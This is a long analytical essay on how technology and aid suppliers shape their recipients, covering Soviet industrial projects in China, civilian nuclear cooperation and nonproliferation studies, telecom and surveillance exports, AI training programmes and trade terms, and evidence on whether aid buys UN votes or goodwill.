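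But distance from Jinmen may have mattered for other reasons. In 1980 China opened its first four special economic zones, where foreign investors faced fewer restrictions. All four were on the south-east coast, and one was Xiamen itself. Firms in this region had a long head start in competing for customers, which could easily have led them to do more research. Jin adjusts for distance to the coast, to ports and to Beijing, and the pattern survives when the sample excludes every city within 800 kilometres of Jinmen, including all four zones. A second instrument, farmland per person, gives a drop of 33 points. But the provinces with the most farmland per person are mostly in the north, so both instruments could reflect the same regional difference. The jump from 6 points to 36 is also large. Jin attributes it to innovative firms moving to host cities, which would hide some of the harm in a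 simple comparison. It seems reasonable to accept that host cities lagged in research, but to doubt that the projects caused a gap as wide as 36 points.

Jin's explanation is about pay. The share of permanent workers' wages that came from bonuses and piece rates (payment per item made) was an estimated 32 percentage points lower in host cities. Jin calculates that this difference lowered the chance of doing research by 42 points, while other effects of the projects, perhaps better access to technology, raised it by 6. In an earlier version, *The Legacies of the Soviet Influence in the 1950s* (2021), Jin blamed management methods that gave people too little incentive to innovate. In the 2023 version, Jin more tentatively suggests that success under central planning made collective habits last longer. Firms in host cities employed more people with college degrees, so lack of skill was not the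 problem.

Patent records suggest that the legacy was fading. Firms in host cities were 15 percentage points less likely to obtain a patent between 2001 and 2005, but only 6 points less likely between 2011 and 2015. There was no clear gap in invention patents, which require the largest technical advance.

Jin's results and those of Giorcelli and Li can both be right, because a trained steel plant can outperform an untrained one even if other firms in its city do less research than firms in Xiamen. Giorcelli and Li cite consistent evidence from Stephan Heblich and colleagues, who found that counties with projects were well ahead of similar counties in the 1980s but had lost their lead by 2010 because they had specialised too narrowly and innovated too little.

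The training is harder to blame for what went wrong. Jin counts a city as a host whether its projects had Soviet machinery and experts or China had finished them alone, so the estimates cannot isolate the effect of the experts' lessons. Soviet industry in the 1950s also paid most of its workers by the piece, so Soviet instructors probably didn't teach Chinese managers to avoid piece rates. Central planning and the dominance of huge state-owned factories are more plausible causes. Someone could test this by repeating Jin's comparison separately for host cities that did and did not receive training. If Jin is right about pay, though, a supplier's economic system can leave habits behind even in private companies that never dealt with the supplier, and a recipient that masters the machinery may pick up those habits too.

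### Scientists who could leave

Chinese steel engineers in the 1960s could not take jobs in the United States, but Yugoslav nuclear scientists had more choice about where to work, which hurt their government.

Yugoslavia's ambitious nuclear programme collapsed, and Hymans (2011) argues in *Proliferation Implications of Civil Nuclear Cooperation* that foreign help hastened the collapse. Under its communist leader, Josip Broz Tito, the country received generous nuclear help from the United States, the Soviet Union and several European countries at a time when suppliers did little to prevent military use. Many specialists, however, think such help brought recipients closer to nuclear weapons, and one of them, the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann, concludes that even routine civilian cooperation did so on average.

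The argument draws on the economist Albert Hirschman's observation that unhappy members of an organisation can leave, complain or stay loyal. Foreign training and contacts made it easier for Yugoslav scientists to find work abroad, and also to argue with the regime at home, because they had less to lose. Fewer were willing to spend years on a secret project that other countries disapproved of. Their individually sensible career decisions left the state without the loyal experts it needed.

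Hymans also criticises the common assumption that recipients get whatever suppliers give. Much technical skill is tacit, meaning that people learn it by doing the work and cannot easily write it down. Suppliers often cannot or will not pass it on. The Tangshan workers, for example, had an excellent furnace but produced heaps of scrap.

One country cannot show how often this happens. Yugoslavia began letting its citizens work abroad in the 1960s, when other communist states kept theirs at home, so its scientists could leave unusually easily. India kept enough nuclear scientists to say it could run its Tarapur nuclear plant without American fuel. Statistical studies also disagree. Philipp Bleek's models, which Hymans cites, do not confirm Fuhrmann's result, and in some of them the countries that received civilian help were less likely to get the bomb. Bleek suspected that a factor missing from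 the models explained this.

Training may make a ministry's staff less dependent on the supplier, but it can also make it easier for them to leave the ministry. A ministry that accepts training therefore has reason to ask where the trainees will be working in five years.

### What AI suppliers teach

People with AI skills are more like the Yugoslav physicists than the Chinese steelworkers. Companies around the world want to hire them, and many can work for a foreign employer without leaving home. The supplier that trained them may be among the most eager to hire them.

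What trainees learn matters as much as whether they stay. In the earlier example of a health ministry with a donated assistant for nurses, teaching 4,000 nurses to use the assistant makes it more useful but also harder to replace. The ministry could leave more easily if five engineers learned to run a model on its own machines, test it on local cases and replace it with another. A donor's annual report would list both programmes as training.

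Suppliers have more reason to offer courses in their own products. Huawei and the American network company Cisco run academies at universities abroad that offer certificates in their own technology. Students also gain a good deal of general knowledge, and an engineer who learned on one company's equipment can learn the other's. Alibaba's cloud business has used free token allowances to attract new customers. These give developers practice but also lead them to build their first product on Alibaba's service. The 5,000 training places that Xi Jinping promised developing countries could make recipients more or less independent, depending on whether students learn to adapt and run models or mainly to use Chinese ones.

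American plans put more weight on installing systems, which is the job of the Peace Corps' new technology volunteers. Scott and Pan, who call the scheme the Tech Prosperity Corps, note that it emphasizes American technology and recommend including systems and specialists from allied countries. This would give recipients more choice of suppliers, but it would not settle who maintains the systems after the volunteers leave. Peace Corps volunteers usually serve for about two years, while the Soviet experts were supposed to stay for three, mainly to teach. If a volunteer builds a clinic's AI system alone and then goes home, the clinic is left in the same position as Tangshan.

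Skills also go out of date at different speeds. Tricks for getting good answers from one model may be useless a year later. Collecting clean local data, writing tests and moving an application to a new machine should remain useful much longer, much as quality control outlasted the Soviet furnaces. AI Singapore had those skills and could switch from Meta's models to Alibaba's while keeping its own datasets and tests. A small ministry can now also use a good coding model to help it install a different model, which was never possible with furnaces. But if the coding model runs on the supplier's servers, the ministry could lose access to it at the same time as it loses its engineer.

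Counting trainees or certificates cannot show which of these outcomes is more common. A proper test would follow teams from ministries, hospitals and universities that had applied for a supplier's programme, and use a lottery to divide them into four groups:

- One would receive nothing at first.
- One would receive access to the supplier's models and enough computing to use them.
- One would receive the same access and a course in the supplier's products.
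- One would receive the same access and a course in running, testing and replacing any model.

Two and five years later, researchers would check system logs to see which models each team used, because people's memories of software are poor. They would also give each team a working application and time how long the team took to move it to a rival's model, which directly measures how hard it is to switch. They could turn off the supplier's service for a few days as an exercise and see what kept working. They would also need to trace the trainees, including those who had left, and find out who employed them.

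Such a trial need not be huge. Suppose that, after two years, 30 per cent of teams without a course are using another supplier's model or running one themselves. Researchers would need about 160 teams in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise to 45 per cent among teams that took a course. If each team had five members, the two groups that took courses would fill about 1,600 places, less than a third of the number Xi promised.

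Suppliers may not want to assign training places by lottery, or to publish the results if graduates prove able to leave the supplier. Researchers could still learn something from courses that are cancelled by a budget cut or diplomatic quarrel after the organisers have chosen the students. Before the first class, they would have to collect the names of everyone chosen, because suppliers have the least reason to keep track of people who never got to go.

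## Rules and standards that come with the technology

Spain bought nuclear power stations from American, French and German companies and wrote few rules of its own for them. Its regulator applied the rules of the country each design came from, so the American-designed plants followed American requirements and the German-designed plant at Trillo followed German ones. This suited a small regulator, because the safety calculations for each reactor already assumed those rules. It also meant that officials in Washington partly decided how Spain's American-designed plants should run.

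A supplier can also put rules in the contract, as the United States did when it required inspections in return for reactor fuel. Technical standards often come with the equipment, though recipients sometimes change them. In 2006 Brazil chose Japan's standard for digital television over the American and European ones, but it replaced the video compression and the interactive software. The two countries then promoted the altered version across South America.

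A recipient may follow the giver's rules only to keep the supplies coming, so compliance is limited evidence that the giver's values have spread. Better evidence would be a recipient that kept following the rules after the giver could no longer enforce them.

### The nuclear bargain

American officials expected trade to spread their rules. A National Security Council paper of December 1957 predicted that American pre-eminence in civilian nuclear technology would "enhance general acceptance of effective safeguards". The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded that year, both inspects nuclear facilities and helps its members use nuclear technology.

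The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, turned the exchange into a general bargain. The Arms Control Association's *The NPT at 50* sets out its terms. The five recognised nuclear powers promised to work towards disarmament and to help the other members acquire peaceful nuclear technology, and in return the other members promised never to seek nuclear weapons. Many of the members without nuclear weapons thought this unfair, and Argentina called it "the disarmament of the disarmed".

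Suppliers have since asked for more. In 1978 the United States began to require safeguards on all of a customer's nuclear facilities, which India refused, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group adopted the same condition in 1992. In 2009 the United Arab Emirates went further and promised Washington that it would neither enrich uranium nor separate plutonium. It was buying its reactors from South Korea, but the Korean design contained American technology, so the Emirates needed American consent. They also secured a right to reopen the terms if Washington gave a neighbour a better deal.

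American officials call this promise the "gold standard" but have persuaded few other countries, mainly Taiwan, to make it. Cleary (2012), in *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel-Making*, judged the American record on fuel-making hardly "steadfast". The Center on Global Energy Policy (2020) describes Washington's conditions as among the most controversial problems in American nuclear energy policy, since customers can buy elsewhere. *A New Approach to Civil Nuclear Cooperation Policy*, a policy speech from the New Paradigms Forum, takes the opposing view and claims that global standards improve "in direct proportion to our suppliers' commercial success".

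The treaty's record seems to support that claim. Only North Korea has withdrawn, and no country has managed to produce nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its safeguards, according to CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* But a country that never wanted a bomb gives up nothing by signing, so its good behaviour afterwards is weak evidence that the treaty restrained it. This is selection bias, since members may differ from non-members in ways that would have produced the same result without the treaty.

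Statisticians have not settled what effect the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) has had on the spread of nuclear weapons. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* counts thirteen quantitative studies with varied results, and asks whether the effect can be measured at all. The answer can depend on which historian's dates a researcher uses for the start of each weapons programme. With one set of dates, signing the treaty is associated with a 90 per cent lower chance of starting a programme in a given year, while with another the reduction is about 55 per cent and could easily be due to chance.

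### Did civilian help spread the means instead?

Under the same bargain, recipients got trained physicists, reactors and sometimes equipment for handling plutonium. In *Spreading Temptation*, Fuhrmann (2009) concluded from more than 2,000 cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000 that such help made countries more likely to seek and acquire nuclear weapons, especially when they faced military threats. He argued that even training scientists adds to the danger and that no assistance is "proliferation-proof".

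Part of the argument is that nuclear assistance makes a country more able to build weapons. Between 1958 and 1964, India built a plant to separate plutonium with chemical equipment bought from the United States and Europe, and Americans trained some of the people involved. The Soviet Union is thought to have trained more than 300 North Korean nuclear scientists, and it completed a research reactor at Yongbyon in 1965. The other part is that scientists and officials who are most of the way to a weapon may be tempted to finish it. South African policymakers later attributed their weapons programme to a "technological can-do mentality".

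*The Nuclear Marketplace and Grand Strategy*, Fuhrmann's 2008 doctoral thesis, sets out the statistical design. The analysis follows each country year by year from 1950 until it begins a weapons programme. It estimates how the hazard, the chance that a country without a programme will start one in a given year, changes with the number of agreements the country has signed. The estimates adjust for wealth, industry, rivalries, military disputes, alliances, democracy and trade.

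Each extra agreement raised the hazard of starting a programme by 11 per cent and of acquiring a weapon by 12 per cent. Argentina had 15 agreements in 1968 and 23 in 1978, the year it began its programme by this dating. Fuhrmann adds up eight increases of 11 per cent and reports a hazard 88 per cent higher, but the increases multiply in this kind of model, so the figure should be about 130 per cent. Other influences were much larger. The hazard was 868 per cent higher for a country with an enduring rival than for a similar country without one, and 325 per cent higher for an industrialised country.

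The number of agreements is a crude measure of how much help a country received. Luxembourg has 63 on Fuhrmann's list, more than China or India, presumably because agreements made by European institutions count for every member. If each agreement really raised the likelihood of starting a weapons programme by 11 per cent, Luxembourg would be more than 700 times as likely to start one as an identical country with no agreements. More than twenty countries signed agreements related to nuclear power but never started building a power reactor.

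A government might also have sought civilian help because it had already decided to build a bomb. Fuhrmann tests for this with instrumental variables, as Jin did for the Chinese host cities. The instruments include each country's energy needs, the oil price, its neighbours' nuclear imports and whether it was a rival of a superpower. The link still holds, but rivalry with the United States could plainly make a country want a bomb whatever help it received.

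Suppliers' choices also distort the comparison. In separate work, Fuhrmann finds that countries offering nuclear help favour allies, fellow democracies and the enemies of their enemies. Countries in the last group often have a dangerous neighbour, which gives them a reason to want nuclear weapons whether or not anyone helps them with reactors.

### Fifteen weapons programmes

In *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017), the political scientist Nicholas Miller examines whether countries that build power reactors become more likely to seek nuclear weapons. He counts 17 countries that sought them between 1954 and 2009. Ten had a power reactor finished or under construction at some point during the effort, but only five (Argentina, Brazil, India, Iran and Pakistan) had started their energy programme first. Of those five, only Argentina already had a power reactor running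 when it began seeking nuclear weapons. Another 28 countries had energy programmes and never pursued nuclear weapons, though four of them considered it.

The yearly comparison, which stops in 2000, contains very few events. The number of programmes begun can be worked out from Miller's percentages.

| Situation of the country | Country-years observed | Weapons programmes begun | Chance in a given year (per cent) |
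|---|---|---|---|
| No power reactor running | 5,606 | 14 | 0.25 |
| Power reactor running | 592 | 1 | 0.17 |
| No power reactor running or under construction | 5,418 | 11 | 0.20 |
| Power reactor running or under construction | 780 | 4 | 0.51 |

Countries with a running reactor appear slightly less likely than others to start a nuclear weapons programme, but when countries with unfinished reactors are included, the group appears more than twice as likely to start one. Much of this difference is due to Iran, which began its weapons programme during the war with Iraq, when work on its Bushehr reactor had stopped. Without Iran, the difference could easily be due to chance.

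Miller then adjusts for wealth, industry and security in nine versions of the model. Seven show a negative link between reactors and weapons programmes, but none of the nine estimates is statistically distinguishable from zero. Among the versions that adjust for wealth and industry, the one most favourable to Fuhrmann's side puts the odds of starting a weapons programme 40 per cent higher for countries with energy programmes, and roughly seven times as high for industrialised countries. Miller deliberately does not adjust for treaty membership or cooperation agreements, because reactors may lead to bombs through these, and adjusting for them could hide a real effect. Miller acknowledges that with only fifteen weapons programme starts in the data, the analysis could miss a moderate effect in either direction.

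The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest, because Fuhrmann counts agreements on training, research reactors and much else, while Miller counts only reactors built to supply electricity. A few dozen trained physicists may help a government that wants a bomb, but if many of its power stations depend on foreign fuel, it may also have a great deal to lose by pursuing one.

Miller offers evidence for the second half of that claim. In 60 declassified American intelligence assessments of countries seeking nuclear weapons, analysts underestimated the weapons programme in 4 of the 27 cases where the country had power reactors, built or under construction, and in 17 of the 33 where it had none. They were hardly more accurate about countries with reactors, because they tended to overestimate those programmes instead. Still, a government that wants to avoid attention would prefer to be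 underestimated. Countries with reactors also faced American sanctions in 29 per cent of the years in which they were seeking weapons, compared with 8.9 per cent for countries without them.

This creates a selection problem for Miller. If power reactors attract inspectors and spies, a government set on a bomb has reason to avoid them, as Israel, Iraq after 1981 and Syria did. Countries with nuclear energy programs may have a good record partly because governments that wanted a bomb chose not to build power reactors.

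### What held Sweden and Taiwan back

The case histories show the restraint more clearly than the counts do. In the late 1940s, Sweden planned to generate electricity and make plutonium for bombs as a by-product. Its heavy water came from the United States under an agreement that made military use awkward, and a plant to separate the plutonium would not have paid for itself as a civilian project until 1975. By 1963, Swedish officials had concluded that light-water reactors running on American enriched uranium would be cheaper. Washington kept the price of that uranium low partly to encourage this choice. Sweden got cheaper power, along with American inspections and plutonium less suited to weapons. It had other reasons to give up the bomb, including opposition at home, but its energy planners had made the military option much more expensive.

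Taiwan faced a more direct threat. At a 1977 meeting in Taiwan on American demands about its nuclear programme, most of the officials present said that Taiwan had to accept, because nuclear stations would soon produce half its electricity and the United States controlled the fuel. Taiwan also depended on American protection, as South Korea did when it abandoned its French plutonium plant. Lanoszka concludes in *Atomic Assurance* that a protected ally's economic or technological reliance on the United States does more than anything else to halt a weapons programme, though deliberate American coercion has mattered less than analysts assume.

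In both places the supplier gained leverage or gave the recipient more to lose from a forbidden choice. Neither is evidence that anyone's values changed. Japan is closer to an example of such a change. Its nuclear industry and that industry's allies in government have a strong interest in keeping the program peaceful, partly because foreign suppliers would otherwise stop selling them uranium. After North Korea's 2006 test, industry officials opposed even discussing a Japanese weapon. A domestic lobby now supported a rule that began as a foreign condition. However, the Japanese public opposed nuclear weapons long before that lobby existed, and the American military guarantee reduced the country's need for them.

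Four countries acquired nuclear weapons while they had nuclear energy programmes. France faced no American sanctions, although it had chosen gas-graphite reactors because they could make plutonium without foreign supplies. South Africa used its energy plans to justify an enrichment plant. The United States sanctioned India and Pakistan in the late 1970s but waived the penalties when it had other priorities. CNAS's *Toward a More Proliferated World?* predicts that sanctions will become even less effective as countries learn to reduce their impact and American financial dominance weakens.

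### Help in exchange for inspections

Researchers have raised the same suspicion about the IAEA's own aid as about the bilateral agreements. Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow found in *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014) that countries receiving the agency's technical help with the nuclear fuel cycle were more likely to seek nuclear weapons. The link is plausible because the fuel cycle includes enrichment and plutonium separation, which can produce material for bombs.

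Getmansky shows in *Who Gets What from IOs?* that the agency's fuel-cycle aid went to relatively well-off members, while poorer ones were more likely to get help with farming and health. Richer countries are also better able to build weapons. Between 2004 and 2012 the average member received only about 400,000 dollars a year, much of it for things like pest control and radiotherapy. Advice on the fuel cycle may be worth far more than it costs, but grants this small seem unlikely to persuade a government to start a weapons programme. A government already considering one would have good reason to apply. Public records cannot settle the matter because they list only the countries that received aid, and a country missing from the list may have been refused or may never have applied.

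Getmansky also finds that countries whose foreign policy differed from Washington's became more likely to receive aid after they accepted the Additional Protocol. This agreement lets inspectors look for undeclared nuclear material as well as check what a country has declared. Accepting it made no such difference for countries whose foreign policy was closer to Washington's. The agency's donors apparently used aid to reward governments that would not otherwise have cooperated.

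Iran accepted such a rule in exchange for benefits and abandoned it after losing them. The IAEA refused to help Iran with a research reactor in 2006. In 2015 Iran agreed to inspections under the Additional Protocol as part of its deal with the major powers, and it then asked for aid again. The United States left the deal in 2018 and restored its sanctions, and Iran stopped applying the protocol in February 2021.

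### Telephone standards

Unlike the rules for a reactor, the most important rules for a telephone network are agreed in committees before anyone sells the equipment. Phones and masts from different makers have to work together, so companies send engineers to 3GPP, the body that writes the standards for mobile networks, to argue for designs on which they hold patents. In 2016 Huawei and other Chinese firms backed one way of correcting transmission errors for 5G, and Qualcomm and other Western firms backed another. 3GPP adopted both. 5G uses the method Qualcomm favoured for data and the one Huawei favoured, which is based on the work of the Turkish professor Erdal Arıkan, for control signals.

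Success in a committee like this brings royalties and a head start in making equipment, but it has little effect on a recipient's politics. People with 5G phones use both methods, and this doesn't bring them closer to Chinese or American views.

Other proposals have been more political. In 2019 the Financial Times reported that ZTE, Dahua and China Telecom were proposing facial recognition standards at the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency. It also reported that governments in Africa, the Middle East and Asia often adopt ITU standards as policy. The same year Huawei, two Chinese state telephone companies and a Chinese ministry proposed New IP, a redesign of the internet's basic protocols. Critics said it would build more central control into the network. The ITU's secretary-general at the time, Houlin Zhao, was a Chinese official, but the proposal still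 needed members' agreement, and the ITU did not take it up.

### Cameras and the governments that buy them

Surveillance equipment is the hardest digital case because it gives the recipient's police a new power whatever rules come with it. Chinese companies have sold or financed camera networks, control rooms and facial recognition in many countries, usually calling the result a "safe city".

The economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman found that local unrest in China led police to buy more facial recognition, and that these purchases reduced later protests. They also found that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely than other countries to import Chinese surveillance AI, especially in years of unrest. They did not find this pattern in American AI exports or in Chinese exports of other advanced technologies. Imports of Chinese surveillance AI also coincided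 with declines in the quality of the buyer's political institutions.

Demand explains much of this. A government that buys cameras in a year of protests has probably already decided to crack down, and its courts and press might have weakened without the cameras. But the Chinese results suggest that the equipment works, so it may still have made repression easier and more effective.

The political scientists Erin Baggott Carter and Brett Carter compared countries after they received technology from Huawei. Digital repression increased in autocracies, but they found no effect in democracies, which they attribute to privacy laws, institutions that punish abuses and active civil society groups. This fits poorly with the idea that equipment spreads its maker's politics, since the same company's products had different effects depending on who ran them.

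Ecuador falls between these groups. Chinese companies supplied its emergency camera network, which opened in 2011 under President Rafael Correa. The New York Times reported in 2019 that footage also went to the domestic intelligence agency, which had a history of harassing Correa's opponents. Correa's successor had broken with him and had reason to distrust the network, but he kept it. Police and the public valued it for emergency calls, and the new government inherited the means to misuse it along with the equipment.

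Training may change laws more directly. Freedom House, an American organisation that monitors political rights, reported in 2018 that Chinese officials had held seminars on managing information or new media for representatives of 36 of the 65 countries it had assessed. Vietnam passed a cybersecurity law resembling China's soon after one such course. But Vietnam is a one-party state that had long jailed bloggers, and it would very likely have wanted such a law anyway. A better test would compare a democracy that adopted Chinese-style rules after its officials attended a seminar with a similar one that sent nobody.

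### AI rules as a term of trade

The strictest conditions on AI have so far concerned who may use American chips. To get them, countries such as Qatar accept controls on access and checks on customers, much as reactor buyers accepted inspectors. Downloaded models come with far fewer obligations, and even Meta's licence for Llama, which forbids certain uses, is hard to enforce against someone running a copy on a private server. Full-stack packages therefore give Washington a way to attach rules that open-weight models do not give Beijing.

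Technical standards for AI have spread quickly and without anyone's permission. Many AI services, including DeepSeek's, accept requests in the format that OpenAI designed for its own services. The United States succeeded in setting this standard, which also makes it easier for users to switch away from American services.

Trade agreements place greater limits on a recipient's laws. Since 2020 the agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada has barred each government from demanding a company's source code, or the algorithms expressed in it, as a condition of selling software in its market. Regulators may still ask for them in a specific investigation. A government could therefore examine an AI system after a complaint but might have difficulty requiring access to every system before it goes on sale.

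In October 2025 Malaysia signed a trade agreement with similar language on source code. It also promised not to make American social media and cloud companies pay part of their revenue into a domestic fund, and to consult Washington before making certain digital trade agreements with other countries. The following month South Korea promised not to discriminate against American companies in its rules for digital services, including online platforms. Both governments made these promises to limit American tariffs, not in exchange for AI. The leverage came from access to the American market, so a country that used no American models could have faced the same demands.

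The promises left room for regulation. South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. It requires companies to label AI-generated content and large foreign providers to appoint a local representative, with fines suspended for at least the first year. In the same month, less than three months after signing the trade agreement, Malaysia blocked Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, because people were using it to make sexual images of women and children without their consent. Indonesia had blocked it a day earlier. Malaysia restored access within two weeks, after xAI added safeguards, and Indonesia followed in February.

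Italy had already done much the same to OpenAI when its data protection authority stopped ChatGPT from processing Italians' data at the end of March 2023. The service returned about a month later with age checks and a way for people to object to the use of their data in training. When the authority acted against DeepSeek in January 2025, the Chinese company replied that European law did not apply to it. Italy could restrict the company's app, but not the weights that Italians had already downloaded.

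## Whether aid buys votes, cooperation or goodwill

Besides compliance with their rules, suppliers usually want a recipient to vote with them at the United Nations, cooperate with their armed forces and think well of them. Gifts of AI are too recent to provide much evidence of these effects, but researchers have looked for them in ordinary foreign aid since the 1960s, and their results are the best guide to what an AI gift might achieve.

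The main difficulty in working out whether aid wins support is that donors give to their friends. Israel has received more American military finance than any other country, and in 2024 it voted with the United States at the UN 89 per cent of the time, according to Jupp and Korde's *National Security Best Buys in Foreign Assistance* (2026). The two governments would agree on a great deal without the money, and Washington sends the money partly because they agree. Anyone who simply compares recipients with other countries will mistake existing friendship for an effect of the aid. Researchers therefore look for changes in aid that were unrelated to how friendly the recipient was.

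### Votes at the United Nations

Ten of the UN Security Council's 15 seats rotate among countries that serve for two years and cannot stand again immediately, so a small country's vote becomes more valuable for a fixed period with known dates. Kuziemko and Werker (2006), in *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?*, compared the American aid each developing country received while on the council with what it received in other years between 1946 and 2001. Aid rose by 59 per cent while a country was on the council. For a country that received the average amount, about 26 million dollars a year in 1996 prices, the increase was roughly 16 million.

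The increase depended on how much the council mattered at the time, which Kuziemko and Werker judged by counting New York Times articles that mentioned it. In the third of years with the least coverage, members got essentially no extra aid. In the third with the most, their aid rose by nearly 170 per cent, or about 110 per cent after adjusting for national income. Countries begin campaigning for a seat years ahead, so they could not have timed their membership to coincide with a crisis.

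| Year | American aid compared with the country's usual level (per cent) | Clearly different from usual? |
|---|---|---|
| Year before election | −4 | No |
| Year of election | +52 | Marginally |
| First year on the council | +55 | No |
| Second year on the council | +104 | Yes |
| First year after leaving | +22 | No |
| Second year after leaving | +16 | No |

This timing makes innocent explanations less likely. If a seat had merely drawn attention to a poor country's needs, the aid should have lasted after the country's term ended. If the country had been gaining influence anyway, aid should have been rising before the election.

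But Kuziemko and Werker measured what the United States paid, not how the members voted. Some members may have taken money for votes they would have cast anyway. Yemen lost American aid for refusing to support the use of force against Iraq before the 1991 Gulf War, so the prospect of punishment had not been enough to win its support. In 2003 Washington reportedly made council members "promises of rich rewards" for backing an invasion of Iraq, but the council never authorised one. France had threatened a veto, though, which made the smaller members' votes worth less.

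The General Assembly, where every country votes on dozens of resolutions a year, allows a more direct test. Dreher, Nunnenkamp and Thiele (2006), in *Does US Aid Buy UN General Assembly Votes?*, calculated how often each of 143 countries voted the same way as the United States between 1973 and 2002. They separated project aid, which pays for particular things such as schools or power lines, from programme aid, which a government can use more freely. Friendly countries might receive more American aid and vote with the United States anyway, so the study used aid from the Netherlands, Denmark, Norway and Sweden as an instrumental variable, the method Jin used for the Chinese host cities. These four donors had a reputation for giving according to need and ignored UN votes, so where American aid rose and fell with theirs, the reason was probably need too.

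After this correction, American project aid had no reliable effect on votes, while programme aid did. Most of the effect came from general budget support, which is money paid straight into the recipient's treasury. Untied grants, which the recipient doesn't have to spend on the donor's goods, also affected votes. Both effects were more than twice as large on resolutions that the State Department considered important. Aid from the other six large Western donors did not have a similar effect.

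The effect was small even for the United States. In the 2008 journal version of the study, the three economists calculated that a 1 per cent increase in programme aid raised agreement by 0.03 per cent. At that rate, a country that voted with Washington on 30 resolutions out of 100 would vote with it on about 31 if its programme aid doubled.

The estimate may also be unreliable, because aid from the four humanitarian donors predicted American aid only weakly. The correction also more than tripled the estimated effect of programme aid. If the United States had mainly been rewarding friends, correcting for that should have made the effect smaller.

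American officials have mostly concluded that aid does not buy votes. Jupp and Korde interviewed senior diplomats, soldiers and aid officials from both parties, who generally agreed that countries vote according to their long-term alignment. The exceptions they named were Israel and a few Pacific island states whose special treaties bring them American money. These officials had spent their careers handling aid and had reason to speak well of it, but an ambassador could easily overlook one extra vote in a hundred.

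UN votes are an imperfect measure of alignment. DW, the German broadcaster, points out that Hungary voted at the UN to condemn Russia's invasion of Ukraine while its prime minister promised to block European sanctions on Russia's nuclear industry. Blocking those sanctions was almost certainly more valuable to Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear company, than Hungary's vote at the UN would have been.

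### Military aid and who needs whom

Military aid ought to give the donor strong influence, because a government that feels threatened has a lot to lose if its weapons stop coming. Sullivan, Tessman and Li (2011), in *US Military Aid and Recipient State Cooperation*, tested this with a measure of cooperation built from records of what governments did to and for one another. They controlled for how similar each country's preferences already were to Washington's, and jointly estimated the effects of aid and cooperation on each other.

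Between 1990 and 2004, governments that received American military aid were less cooperative than governments that received none, and with few exceptions, more aid led to less cooperation. Aid tended to fall in the years after a recipient became more cooperative and often rose after it became less cooperative, so Washington was not using aid as a reward.

In *Is Military Aid an Effective Tool for U.S. Foreign Policy?*, Sullivan thinks that what she calls reverse leverage best fits this pattern. The United States gives the most aid to countries it needs something from, such as bases, oil or intelligence. Those countries can often find another source of weapons more easily than Washington can find another country in the right place. American forces in Afghanistan relied on supply roads through Pakistan, and Washington kept paying Pakistan's army while the army kept its ties to the Taliban.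 Georgia, which had much less to bargain with, sent 2,000 soldiers to Iraq after its American aid increased enormously.

Reverse leverage might also explain why the correction in the General Assembly study raised the estimate. If Washington sends more money to governments that are moving away from it, a simple comparison will understate the effect of the aid.

*Foreign Aid and Policy Concessions* (2026), a study of counterterrorism assistance, finds that more conditional military aid is associated with less cooperation on security. The Institute for Global Affairs' *Does the Security Assistance the US Provides Really Work?* (2026) is more favourable. It concludes that aid tends to influence partners best when it has conditions, but that Washington is reluctant to set them because recipients can credibly threaten to turn to its rivals. Both could be right if donors spend most on the partners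 who are hardest to persuade. During the Cold War, many American allies had no other protector to turn to, including South Korea when it gave up its French plutonium plant.

Jupp and Korde's interviewees still considered military aid the most dependable kind, but they were thinking of particular services. Egypt, which came to rely almost entirely on American military aid after it broke with Moscow, lets American naval convoys through the Suez Canal on special terms and lets American aircraft fly over its territory. Aid can evidently pay for such services without bringing the recipient's wider foreign policy any closer to the donor's.

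### What people think of the giver

Polls provide little evidence that the largest recipients of aid like the donor most. The United States committed about 1.8 billion dollars to Jordan in 2024, yet approval of the United States there was 25 per cent in recent polling. In Bangladesh, which received about 572 million dollars, approval was 45 per cent. Vietnam and Cambodia each received less than Bangladesh, and approval was above 60 per cent in both. American policy towards Israel probably affects Jordanians' opinion of the United States more than aid does.

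Comparing people within the same country avoids much of this problem. *Foreign Aid and Soft Power* (Blair, Marty and Roessler, 2021) combined opinion surveys from 38 African countries with the locations of Chinese and American aid projects. Donors choose where to build, so people near a project may have differed from everyone else before it arrived. The paper therefore used spatial difference-in-differences, a method that compares people near projects already under way with people near places that will get one later. As an invented example, suppose 60 per cent of people near a Chinese project under way like China, compared with 50 per cent of people who live far from any project. If 58 per cent of people near places still awaiting a project also like China, the project added only about 2 points, not the 10 that the first comparison suggests.

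American aid appeared to increase support for the United States and strengthened people's belief in elections and other liberal democratic values. Chinese aid did not increase support for China and may have reduced it. It did not weaken belief in democracy either, and may have strengthened it. It raised support for Britain, France and other former colonial powers, perhaps because people preferred those countries' projects to China's.

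The American result is among the best evidence that aid can spread a giver's values, but the Chinese result suggests that it doesn't always do so. Local corruption may explain part of the difference, since Ann-Sofie Isaksson and Andreas Kotsadam found in 2018 that it was more widespread around active Chinese projects in Africa.

Later work has found better results for China. Lukas Wellner and colleagues used Gallup polls from 126 countries between 2006 and 2017 and found that completed Chinese projects raised approval of China's government on average, though the result depended on whether they compared districts, countries or groups of countries.

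The clearest evidence of how much goodwill aid creates, and how long it lasts, comes from northern Pakistan, where an earthquake in October 2005 brought in many foreign relief workers. Tahir Andrabi and Jishnu Das surveyed villages four years later. Trust in foreigners was 6 percentage points lower for every 10 kilometres further from the fault line, where there had been less foreign help. Trust in local people did not change with distance, so the earthquake had not simply made survivors more trusting. The gain was substantial and lasted at least four years, but foreigners had come in person to help these people after a disaster.

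Health programmes can also win goodwill. Benjamin Goldsmith, Yusaku Horiuchi and Terence Wood found that the large American programme against HIV, which began in 2003, substantially improved opinion of the United States in recipient countries. But Jupp and Korde report that an American-backed hepatitis C programme in Egypt did little for Egyptians' view of the United States, even though it helped cut the price of a course of treatment from 84,000 dollars to 900. They also warn that recipients often don't know who paid. After Hurricane Dorian hit the Bahamas in 2019, an American team provided life-saving help, while China handed out mobile phones and got more publicity.

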